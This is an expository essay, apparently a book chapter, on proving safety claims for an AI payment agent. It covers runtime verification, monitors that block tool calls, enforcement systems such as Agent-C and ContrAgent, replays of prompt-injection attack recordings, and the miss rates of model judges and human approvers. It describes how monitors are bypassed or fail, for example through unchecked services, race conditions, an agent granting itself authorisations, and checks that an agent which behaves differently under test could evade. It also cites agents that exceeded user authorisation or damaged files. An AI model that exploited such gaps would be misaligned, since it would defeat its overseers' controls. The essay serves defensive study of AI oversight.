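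REST also tested one product, in its final formulation, for four years, and the studies after licensing examined the same vaccine. An agent's vendor may change the model several times in four years, so later results may come from a different system than the one first tested.

Active follow-up is easy for Rule A because the company can compare every payment with the bank statement. For Rule B, the company could contact a random sample of suppliers and check what the agent had told them. Waiting for complaints would mean relying on voluntary reports, and a supplier who doesn't know it has been misled has no reason to complain.

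The agent makes 70,000 payments in a week, as many as there were infants in REST, so evidence accumulates quickly. But if the company discovers a wrong payment only after 42 days, the agent will have made another 420,000 payments by then. Pocock noted the same problem in cancer trials, where new patients join while doctors wait to see whether earlier ones respond.

No stopping boundary can support the claim that an agent will never cause a particular harm, because the boundary is triggered only after harm has occurred. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance, on each payment, of sending the company's entire cash reserve to a thief. If it makes 3.65 million payments in a year, the chance of at least one such transfer is 97%. An alarm that stops the agent immediately after the first transfer would prevent a second, but it wouldn't reduce the chance of the first.

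The cash reserve therefore needs a blocking claim. If the payment software stops every such order, the company can still count the blocked attempts and pause the agent when the count reaches a boundary, without losing money while it collects the evidence.

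## Runtime verification: checking each action against a rule

To protect its cash reserve, the company needs a program that stops a forbidden order before it reaches the bank. Researchers in runtime verification study which rules such a monitor can check while a system runs, and what its checks prove. They don't need to know how the system chooses its actions. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, treats a language model as an opaque component whose reasoning nobody can verify, though a monitor can check its observable behaviour.

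### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of events in one run of a system, in the order the monitor receives them. The payment agent's trace contains its payment orders, its messages and the replies from the database. A property is a rule that every possible trace either satisfies or violates.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions of two classes of property in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A safety property is a rule that can only be broken at a definite point. Any trace that breaks it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can bring back into compliance. For Rule A, the ban on paying unlisted accounts, the trace up to and including the first such payment is a bad prefix. Even if the money is later recovered, the trace still contains the banned payment.

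A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, so whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still comply. "The agent eventually answers every supplier's question" is a liveness property, because even after a year of silence the agent could still answer. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Pay each approved invoice exactly once" requires the agent never to pay an approved invoice twice (safety) and to pay it eventually (liveness).

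### True, false and unknown

While a system is running, its monitor has only the beginning of a trace. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart therefore use three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). The verdict is true if every possible continuation complies with the rule, false if every possible continuation breaks it, and unknown otherwise.

| Rule | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
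|---|---|---|
| Never pay an unlisted account | No | Yes |
| Send the auditor a list of suppliers at some point | Yes | No |
| Answer every supplier's question eventually | No | No |
| Answer every supplier's question within two days | No | Yes |

A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite sequence of further events would settle whether the rule was kept or broken. The rule that every question must eventually be answered is not monitorable, because no finite sequence of events could settle it. Adding a two-day deadline turns it into a safety property, which a monitor can check.

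For Rule A, the verdict can never become true, because the next payment could always be a violation. To support the absolute claim, a monitor must therefore stop any payment that would violate the rule.

Some unknown verdicts resolve when a session ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which monitors an agent's tool calls (its requests to other software). ContrAgent divides "unknown" into "complies so far" and "does not comply so far". If every refund requires a confirmation message, a session with an unconfirmed refund does not comply so far, and the violation becomes final if the session ends without the message.

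### Building the monitor

The monitor for Rule A needs no memory of earlier payments. It releases an order if the account is on the approved list and blocks it otherwise.

Suppose the company adds a rule that no supplier may receive more than $50,000 a day. The monitor now needs a running total for each supplier, reset to zero every midnight, because checking each payment separately would allow three payments of $20,000 to the same supplier. When a payment order arrives, the monitor adds its amount to the supplier's total. If the sum is above $50,000, the monitor blocks the order and leaves the total unchanged. Otherwise it releases the order and stores the new total.

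This monitor allows two orders of $20,000, blocks a third, and then allows a later order for $10,000. If it had counted the blocked order, it would have wrongly refused the later one. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, therefore separates attempts from completed effects. The blocked attempt still belongs in the audit record.

ContrAgent keeps such totals in counters and translates each rule into an automaton, a set of states with instructions for moving between them. The current state and the counters summarise everything relevant about the past, so a check does not need more computation as the trace gets longer.

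Other rules depend on the time between events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, test a rule that allows data to be exported only within 24 hours of consent. Their monitor accepts an export 12 hours after consent and flags an identical one after 48 hours.

### What one trace cannot settle

Suppose a third rule is that one supplier's confidential price must not influence what the agent writes to another. The agent tells supplier B that it can't pay more than $98 a unit. The trace doesn't show whether the agent would have written the same sentence if supplier A had quoted a different price.

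To find out, a tester would have to compare runs that differ only in A's quote. The agent's messages vary even when nothing changes, so the tester would need many runs of each kind to compare how often each message appears. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties, because they concern the whole set of runs a system can produce. Many rules about information flow are hyperproperties, and so is a limit on the violation rate, since a trace with one violation is possible at almost any rate.

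The company can replace such a rule with a stricter one that a monitor can check. For example, it could block any message to B that contains a figure from A's file, though A's price might still influence a figure the agent comes up with itself. It would be more reliable to use a separate copy of the agent for each supplier, with no access to the other suppliers' files or to any shared memory of them.

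### From watching to blocking

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a mechanism that only observes a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. This is because the mechanism has to recognise from the trace so far that the next step would break the rule.

Such a mechanism still can't enforce some safety properties. A monitor can detect that the agent has missed a two-day deadline for an answer, but blocking other actions won't make the agent answer. ContrAgent can indicate which action is due and reject any other, but the session may end before the agent takes that action.

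The idea of a gate that checks every action is older. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data or other resources. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second requirement is now called complete mediation.

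A conditional argument for "never" follows from four premises:

- Every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect.
- The monitor works correctly, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The formal rule forbids everything that the intended boundary forbids.
- The monitor's information matches the real state of affairs.

If all four are true, no violating action takes effect. Ferrando proves a version of this by induction. At the start, no action has taken effect, so there is no violation. Suppose there is still no violation after some number of completed actions. If the monitor blocks the next action, nothing changes. If it releases the action, that action complies with the rule, so there is still no violation. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

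This proof doesn't use the agent's probabilities. The result at the bank is the same whether the agent tries to pay an unlisted account once in a billion orders or every second time. To support a claim about a year of payments, the company therefore needs evidence for the four premises rather than 213 million clean tests. The agent's clean record provides very little of that evidence.

### Actions that bypass the check

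Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support. The bank's policy required verified authorisation before anyone read or changed the records of sensitive customers. The check for deposit accounts was correct and tested, but developers later added services for loans, brokerage and client records that never called it.

Microsoft generated 72 test prompts from the general policy. The agent broke the policy in 8% of the tests, and in 6% after developers strengthened its written instructions. A single rule applied to all the services reduced this to 0% without blocking legitimate requests. Even if all 72 prompts tested the rule, finding no violations would rule out only violation rates above about 4%. Showing that every service calls the rule would be better evidence. The rule also relies on each service to label its records by risk, and the published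 code treats an unlabelled record as ordinary, so a new service without labels could allow violations again.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. Five of the agent's tools could place a casualty's record in a location, but three skipped the check on permitted locations. The researchers found the three gaps in different ways, one only when a live agent happened to expose it. They then wrote a test that tries to place a record in a forbidden location with every such tool and requires a refusal each time.

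That test covers only the tools on the list. The payment company can get stronger evidence by controlling which programs can give orders to the bank. If only the payment software holds the bank credentials, an order from any other program will fail, even if nobody thought to list that program.

### Faults in the monitor

A correct rule can have a faulty implementation. In the evacuation study, one part of the monitor looked up permissions by destination and another by the name of the partner organisation. The hand-written tests didn't reveal this mismatch, but it showed up in randomly generated tests when the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type. That fault blocked too much, but a similar mismatch could make a monitor release what it should block.

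Developers can check a monitor against an independent program for the same rule. Ferrando did this for every sequence of up to four events from a six-event alphabet and found no disagreement in 5,910 verdicts. In the study by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, three separately built monitoring engines flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded runs. The core of one engine has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Such agreement is good evidence that the engines evaluate the formula correctly, but it is no evidence that the formula is the right one.

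A monitor that is correct for one order at a time can still fail because of timing. Suppose a supplier has received $15,000 today and two orders for $20,000 each arrive together. If the monitor checks both before updating the total, each appears to bring it to $35,000, but together they bring it to $55,000. Ferrando's proof therefore needs either software that finishes checking and releasing one order before starting the next, or a separate argument that covers simultaneous actions. It also requires the software to hold an order if the monitor crashes or responds late.

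Protection from tampering has to cover the monitor's data as well as its code. The evacuation agent could originally use its tools to issue the authorisations that its rules required. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this by recording who issued each authorisation and ignoring any from the agent. The payment agent must likewise be unable to edit the approved list.

### When the formula and the boundary differ

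In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a retail agent whose shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts the original method, or any method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It is looser than the policy because it does not require that the customer already has the card, though the shop's refund software may check that separately.

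A formula can also forbid things that matter little. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded customer-service runs against 37 rules from written policies. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed none of them all four times without breaking a rule. But 97% to 99% of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Assessing harm would require looking at the other rules separately.

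Language models can help write the formulas. In ContrAgent, a model drafts each one, and the software translates it back into ordinary language for a person to review. The reviewer still has to notice what is missing. Nobody can write a complete formula for Rule B, the ban on misleading suppliers, so this premise fails for that rule. A monitor can use a model's or a person's judgement instead, but it will then miss some violations.

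### What the monitor's information leaves out

If a company removes a supplier's account from its approved list at ten o'clock but the monitor uses a copy of the list from midnight, the monitor will still release payments to that account, even though its logic is correct. Kamath and colleagues therefore assume that no other process changes the stored data their checks depend on.

Missing information also causes errors. Ferrando's exact condition for a monitor to always be able to give the right answer is that any two histories it cannot distinguish require the same answer. In an experiment with scripted requests, an agent was allowed to send a report about an incident only after approval for that incident. With complete information, two monitors together blocked all six unsafe requests and released both safe ones. Without the incident numbers, they accepted approval for one incident as approval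 for another and released one unsafe report. When they received events from only one of the two software layers, they received no record of the approvals and blocked both safe reports.

The source of the information matters as much as its completeness. The payment agent's statement that a manager has approved an order is not evidence of approval. The monitor needs a record from a system that the manager can write to but the agent cannot.

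### Agents that have to follow shop and airline policies

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs. Agent-C turns the history so far, the proposed call and the rules into a logical formula. A program called a solver then determines whether any continuation could follow the rules. If none could, the model must generate a different call.

The test used 199 customer-service tasks. In 165, a simulated customer made ordinary requests to a shop or an airline, and in 34 the customer wanted something the policy forbids. The researchers ran three trials. With Agent-C, all five models followed the policy in every run.

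The comparison included AgentSpec, an earlier rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. Across all 199 tasks, three open-weight Qwen models followed the policy 38% of the time with no safeguard and 82% of the time with AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec fell short partly because its rules cannot refer to the data that tools store, such as who owns an order. But they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the 82% depends partly on how well they wrote them.

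The table gives results for the ordinary shop tasks. "Completed" means that the agent finished the task and followed the policy.

| Model | Followed policy: no safeguard | Followed policy: AgentSpec | Followed policy: Agent-C | Completed: no safeguard | Completed: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 86% | 100% | 11% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 84% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | not tested | 100% | 71% | 74% |
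| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | not tested | 100% | 77% | 80% |

Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy only 24% of the time on the 17 shop tasks with forbidden requests. A high score on ordinary tasks was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour when customers pushed for something the policy forbade.

### What a score of 100% covers

Agent-C's score measures compliance with the same policies that Agent-C enforces, so the software must get this score if it works as designed. The result is good evidence that the implementation has no major faults in these two settings. It doesn't show whether the formulas match the shop's intentions, and it doesn't cover false statements to customers, which involve no tool call.

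The sample of 199 tasks is also small. If the tasks were independent, a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. Stronger evidence comes from the proof that every call Agent-C releases complies with the formulas, and from whatever supports the proof's premises.

An agent that does nothing can also get a perfect safety score, because it breaks no prohibition. Xiao and colleagues therefore report safety and success separately for ContrAgent. They used 280 tasks from a benchmark in which each task has a written procedure and a label showing whether the procedure permits the customer's request. Safety is the share of forbidden requests that the system blocked, and success is the share of permitted requests that it completed.

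| Safeguard, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Safety here is judged by the benchmark's own labels, so the score could reveal an error in ContrAgent's formulas. ContrAgent scored 100% in six of the seven domains and 83% in the seventh. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the benchmark, which could not distinguish a permitted change from a forbidden one. When they switched to a weaker model, safety with written instructions fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. This result is expected under the argument for "never", because the verdict on an action does not depend on which model proposed it.

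Blocking can still prevent an agent from finishing its work. Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor in 400 simulated evacuations with a scripted planner. It cut the share of missions with a violation from 77% to 0%, but deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. The planner abandoned missions only when no permitted destination was within reach, so these failures were the correct result. Checking an event took about five millionths of a second on average.

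### Replaying old attacks through a monitor

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested how well formal rules detect attacks in recordings that other researchers had published. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They then replayed recordings from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agent.

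The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. An alarm was only about 2.4 times as likely in a successful attack as in a harmless run. If the two were equally probable beforehand, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 50% to about 71%. The monitoring engines applied the rules exactly, so errors in applying them can't explain why the alarms were such weak evidence.

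Kekatos and colleagues trace the problem to the recordings. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, so the user cannot approve anything the agent later proposes. Without recorded approvals, a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. Neither collection has timestamps, so neither can be used to test rules with time limits. In 52.5% of cases in a third collection, which has 1,980 runs and no attacks, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. Useful records are therefore possible, and the researchers list twelve fields that a log should contain.

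More specific rules reduced false alarms where the data allowed such rules. For banking tasks, the researchers replaced "flag every transfer" with "flag transfers to anyone who has not appeared in the account data". False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. Those false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o, but the pattern held across 700 runs with all the recorded models, where the more specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

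These detection rates come from old recordings. In live use, an agent might respond to a blocked action by trying something else, which a replay cannot show.

### Certificates that survive a change of model

A monitor for Rule A can block or allow an order based on the order alone. Some actions, however, only make harm more likely. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proposes a filter for such cases, with an upper limit on the probability that a task ends in irreversible harm.

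Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the agent's situation, such as whether it has permission to change files and whether a user has confirmed the change. For each combination of facts, the filter lists the permitted actions, which always include stopping and handing over to a person. Old logs show how often each action led to each new situation.

Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more actions, starting from situation s. It is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has stopped. With no actions left, it is 0 in every other situation too. In all remaining cases,

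V_k(s) = max over a, max over q, of Σ q(s′) V_(k−1)(s′),

where a is a permitted action, q is a set of probabilities for the next situation s′ that the logs do not rule out, and the sum runs over all the possible next situations. Taking the worst permitted action covers every agent that obeys the filter, including one that tries to do harm. Taking the worst plausible probabilities allows for the limited size of the logs. The company can therefore replace the model without recalculating the limit.

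The margin for the logs comes from an inequality related to Hoeffding's and is similarly wide. Suppose each of 20 situation-action pairs has two possible outcomes and 4,000 records. At 95% confidence, an outcome that never occurred could still have a probability as high as 2.9%.

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a small simulated file system, using logs from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. An alternative filter that gave every unseen event a probability of zero certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm in every test. Baheri and Wei's filter treated unseen actions as maximally uncertain and blocked them if they could lead to harm. It also certified a risk of 0.00, but the adversarial agent never succeeded. Given the wide margins, the certified risk probably depends more on the engineers' list of possible outcomes than on the observed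 frequencies.

They then put seven agents behind the filter: the scripted one, and three Qwen2.5 models at two settings each. Each agent ran 150 tasks, some of which included a malicious instruction in a file. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of an agent's tasks ended in harm. With the filter, none of the 1,050 tasks did. By the rule of three, this puts each agent's harm rate below 2% and the average below 0.29%, at 95% confidence. The filter did not make the agents competent; at one setting, the smallest model caused no harm but completed none of its tasks.

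The certificate depends on four assumptions. The chosen facts and the current action must contain everything relevant to what happens next. Harm must be permanent. Stopping must always be possible and safe. The environment must respond the same way whichever agent acts. The engineers' list must also include every possible outcome. A statistical test can sometimes show that the facts are insufficient, but passing it would not prove that they are sufficient. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about user confirmation, the test rejected the assumption that the facts were sufficient for 4 of 7 situation-action pairs.

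The limit applies to one task of bounded length, so an agent that performs many tasks needs a very low limit. If the certified probability of harm is at most 1 in 1,000 per payment, an agent making 10,000 payments a day could still make an average of ten harmful ones.

### A model learned from the agent's behaviour

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, uses the term "runtime verification" for a method that produces probabilities rather than a verdict on each action. AgentGuard monitors an agent, counts how often the agent moves from one situation to another, and builds a probabilistic model from the frequencies. A program called a model checker then calculates quantities such as the probability that the agent will succeed.

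Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. In the illustration, after the agent forms a hypothesis, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. AgentGuard can use such figures to estimate how many more steps the agent needs, and an operator can stop an agent that seems to be repeating steps without making progress.

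The calculation is exact for the learned model, but that model is an estimate of the agent. AgentGuard gives any move it has never observed a frequency of zero. The alternative filter in Baheri and Wei's test certified a dangerous agent as safe for the same reason. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths. The estimates also describe the current agent, so an agent with a new model would require new observations.

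AgentGuard's output could therefore support a rate claim or a forecast, subject to the same limits on sample size as any other record. Koohestani presents it as a proof of concept and does not compare its estimates with later outcomes. Even if AgentGuard estimated the probability of a payment to an unlisted account at one in a million, the company would still need to check the account against the approved list to stop that payment.

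## Violations that the checker misses

To enforce Rule B, the ban on misleading suppliers, the company needs a person or another language model to judge the agent's messages. Any such judge will miss some violations. The share it catches is its detection sensitivity, s.

### A clean record from an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge reads n messages and finds no violation. If a share p of the messages are misleading and the judge recognises a share s of those, it has a probability ps of finding a violation in any one message. The clean record therefore limits ps, and the rule of three becomes

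p ≤ 3/(ns).

Similarly, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that when a test for harmful answers finds none, the result supports a bound only on the rate of answers that the scoring rule counts as harmful.

If a judge catches only 60% of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 3/n to 5/n. That figure is realistic, since *StepShield* (2026) reports a sensitivity of about 60% for a model judge that looked for rogue behaviour in agents' runs. After 3,000 clean messages, the upper bound would be 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 1,000. The company could bring it back to 1 in 1,000 by having the judge read 5,000 messages, provided it flagged none.

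The bound is much weaker when the share of violations the checker catches is unknown. If that share might be as low as 1%, the 3,000 clean messages show only that the violation rate is below 10%. If it might be zero, they give no bound. Reading more messages wouldn't help, which is why auditors class missed violations as nonsampling risk.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an agent that their company runs to take food and drink orders. An automated gate decides whether each test conversation passes. The gate failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, someone who trusted the gate would have put the share of faulty conversations below 3%.

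A language model that judged the conversations separately from the gate often detected such problems. In one set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its judgements did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check. The s in the formula therefore has to cover the whole path from the message to the recorded verdict.

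### Planting known violations

The company can measure s by planting messages it knows are misleading among those the judge reads. If it plants 59 and the judge catches them all, the company can be 95% confident that s is at least 95%.

The bound on p now depends on two estimates, and either could be wrong. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the company can allow 2.5% for each:

- The judge catches 59 of 59 planted violations, so s is at least 0.025^(1/59), or 93.9%.
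- It finds nothing in 3,000 real messages, so ps is at most 3.69/3,000, or 0.123%.
- Dividing the second figure by the first gives an upper bound on p of 0.131%, or about 1 in 760.

If the judge caught only 60 of 100 planted violations, s could be as low as 49.7%, and the bound on p would rise to about 1 in 400. Planting many more violations helps little once the judge catches them all. If it caught 590 out of 590, the lower limit on s would rise to 99.4%, which would tighten the bound on p by only 6%. Doubling the number of real messages would halve the bound on p.

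A judge can also catch planted violations by flagging everything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested model judges on a simulated support desk, using 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each. A small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct one.

A larger model, acting as judge, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected any of them, because its input was the same as in the correct runs, which it flagged just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the correct originals from its flag rate on the faulty copies. The company could do the same by taking truthful messages, changing one fact in each, and giving the judge both versions.

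### Do planted violations resemble real ones?

The calculation's weakest premise is that planted violations are as easy to spot as real ones. Mohammadi's results for invented promises, the kind of violation that Rule B forbids, show the problem. When told to check every step, the larger model flagged all the faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs, but it caught only 18% of the promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. Of the four sentences used as promises, the model flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs in total. A tester would have measured s as 100% by planting only the first sentence, or as about 2% by planting only the others.

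A deployed checker's miss rate also varies with the test set. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a model to review riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later version missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks and 11% of a set of plainly dangerous commands.

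These sets contain different kinds of action, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of planting. The miss rate for real actions is also uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The measured rate may also be too low, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which excludes violations that nobody noticed.

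Testers can make planted violations more realistic by basing them on real ones. They can also measure s separately for each kind of violation and use the lowest value, which is safe if every real violation belongs to one of those kinds. An expert can also reread a random sample of the messages that the judge passed. This finds real misses but takes a lot of reading when violations are rare. If 1 in 10,000 of the passed messages is misleading, the expert would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

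These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Software engineers have planted bugs to evaluate their tests for half a century, and Mohammadi calls whether such bugs can stand in for real ones a classic question. AI judges add a further doubt, because some AI systems behave differently when tested. A judge that recognises a planted message might check it more carefully than usual.

A value of s measured on one agent may also not hold for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), model judges marked two other models' answers to exam questions. Each judge's score is the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 when marking answers from Gemma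 3. The company should therefore measure s again if the vendor replaces the payment agent's model. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) adds that a model judge may share the failure modes of the agent it judges.

### How often model judges are wrong

Several studies report both kinds of error. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a judge with human labels on replies from assistants that remember earlier conversations. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell authorised requests from unauthorised ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that reviews risky actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

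| Judge | What it looked for | Violations missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (*Remembering More, Risking More*) | Unsafe replies that drew on memory | 1% | 17% |
| Larger model, told to check each step (Mohammadi) | Planted faults at a support desk | 14% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Jing and colleagues) | Requests that a written access policy forbids | 0.2% | 1.3% |
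| Claude Code's check (Anthropic) | Real actions that went beyond the user's authorisation | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic actions of a similar kind | 10% | 0.9% |

For Codex, the last column is the share of real requests that the reviewer refused, and a few of those refusals may have been right.

The choice of judge matters as much as the task. Jing and colleagues gave eight judges the same 160 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions. Two judges made no mistakes, while a content filter built for another purpose allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. In another test, a judge blocked all 80, but in 58 cases only because the software couldn't read its reply and blocked the action by default. A tester who counted only blocked actions would have concluded that the judge recognised all 80 as forbidden.

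Overall accuracy can hide a sensitivity of zero. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) includes a test on 292 recorded runs of web agents, 19 of which had unintended side effects. At the usual threshold, one small judge flagged no side effects, so it missed all 19 of those runs but still classified about 93% of the runs correctly.

Model judges can also miss violations that a program would catch. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge read full transcripts, including every tool call, and the grading program's code. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found, and giving it the audit logs didn't help. The company should therefore have a program compare every quoted price with the database, and use the judge only for what the program can't decide.

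### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose 1 message in 100,000 is misleading, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages. In every 100,000 messages, it will raise about 100 false alarms and correctly flag at most one misleading message.

Each alarm is still strong evidence. If s is 90%, an alarm is 900 times as likely for a misleading message as for an honest one, which is about 30 of Good's decibans. But the odds that a message was misleading started at 1 to 100,000, and the alarm raises them only to about 1 to 111, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time.

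Many judges have false-alarm rates above 0.1%. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured, 100,000 messages would produce 400 false alarms. Even a judge that flags none of 100 honest messages in a test could have a rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 honest messages without a false alarm.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more violations. Claude Code checks actions in two stages. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real violations. Adding the second stage, which reconsiders the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) caps misses at 10% and measures how much usefulness the agent loses. Under that cap, a judge that was barely better than guessing had to block everything, while a larger model reduced the agent's usefulness by only 3%.

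False alarms also make it hard to estimate a violation rate from the judge's flags alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If f is the false-alarm rate, then

p = (share flagged − f)/(s − f).

If the judge flags 2% of all messages, catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages, the estimated violation rate is 1.7%. If the false-positive rate is really 1.5%, the estimate falls to 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues note that this correction can't recover the true rate when the judge flags nothing, as happened with their gate.

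*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to certify that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small sample to measure s and f, the judge labels a large one, and the test allows for the uncertainty in both. One illustration uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge.

When violations are rare, a small error in the estimate of f can outweigh their effect on the share of flagged messages. Suppose the limit is 1 violation in 1,000 messages, and the checker catches 90% of violations (s) and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages (f). An agent exactly at the limit would raise the share of flagged messages from 1% to only 1.09%. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label about 34,000 honest messages before an agent that never misled anyone had a 50% chance of passing. They could instead support the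 same limit by reading 3,000 messages themselves and finding no violations.

The company can avoid this problem by having a person check each flagged message. If the person dismisses every false alarm, f no longer matters and the bound of 3/(ns) applies again. With f at 1%, the judge would flag about 30 of 3,000 messages, so the person would have little to read. The method fails if the person stops paying attention or can't recognise the violation.

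### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the proposed actions are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with the agent, and at one point a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

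The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, a refusal rate of 5% is far too low for Anthropic to treat a tired reviewer's approval as evidence that a message is honest.

The experiment also shows that a second checker may add little. The automated check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. If human and software errors were unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone.

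In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions. When a model handled routine actions and passed on only the others, people approved 46%, so they did not refuse more often when they were prompted less.

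A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the agent asked them about.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% agreed to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted it to call. Approval is an even weaker safeguard for Rule B, because a violation harms the supplier. A clerk could see that a message is misleading and still approve it to get the company a better price.

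Approval also fails when people switch it off or can't see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. The payment company could help its reviewers by showing each claim about a price next to the database record that supports it.

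### How medical trials judge events

Many trials have a committee like the one in the REST vaccine trial, which judged suspected cases without knowing which infants had received the vaccine. Typically, staff remove any mention of the treatment from the patient's records, two doctors compare the records with a written definition, and a third person or the full committee settles disagreements.

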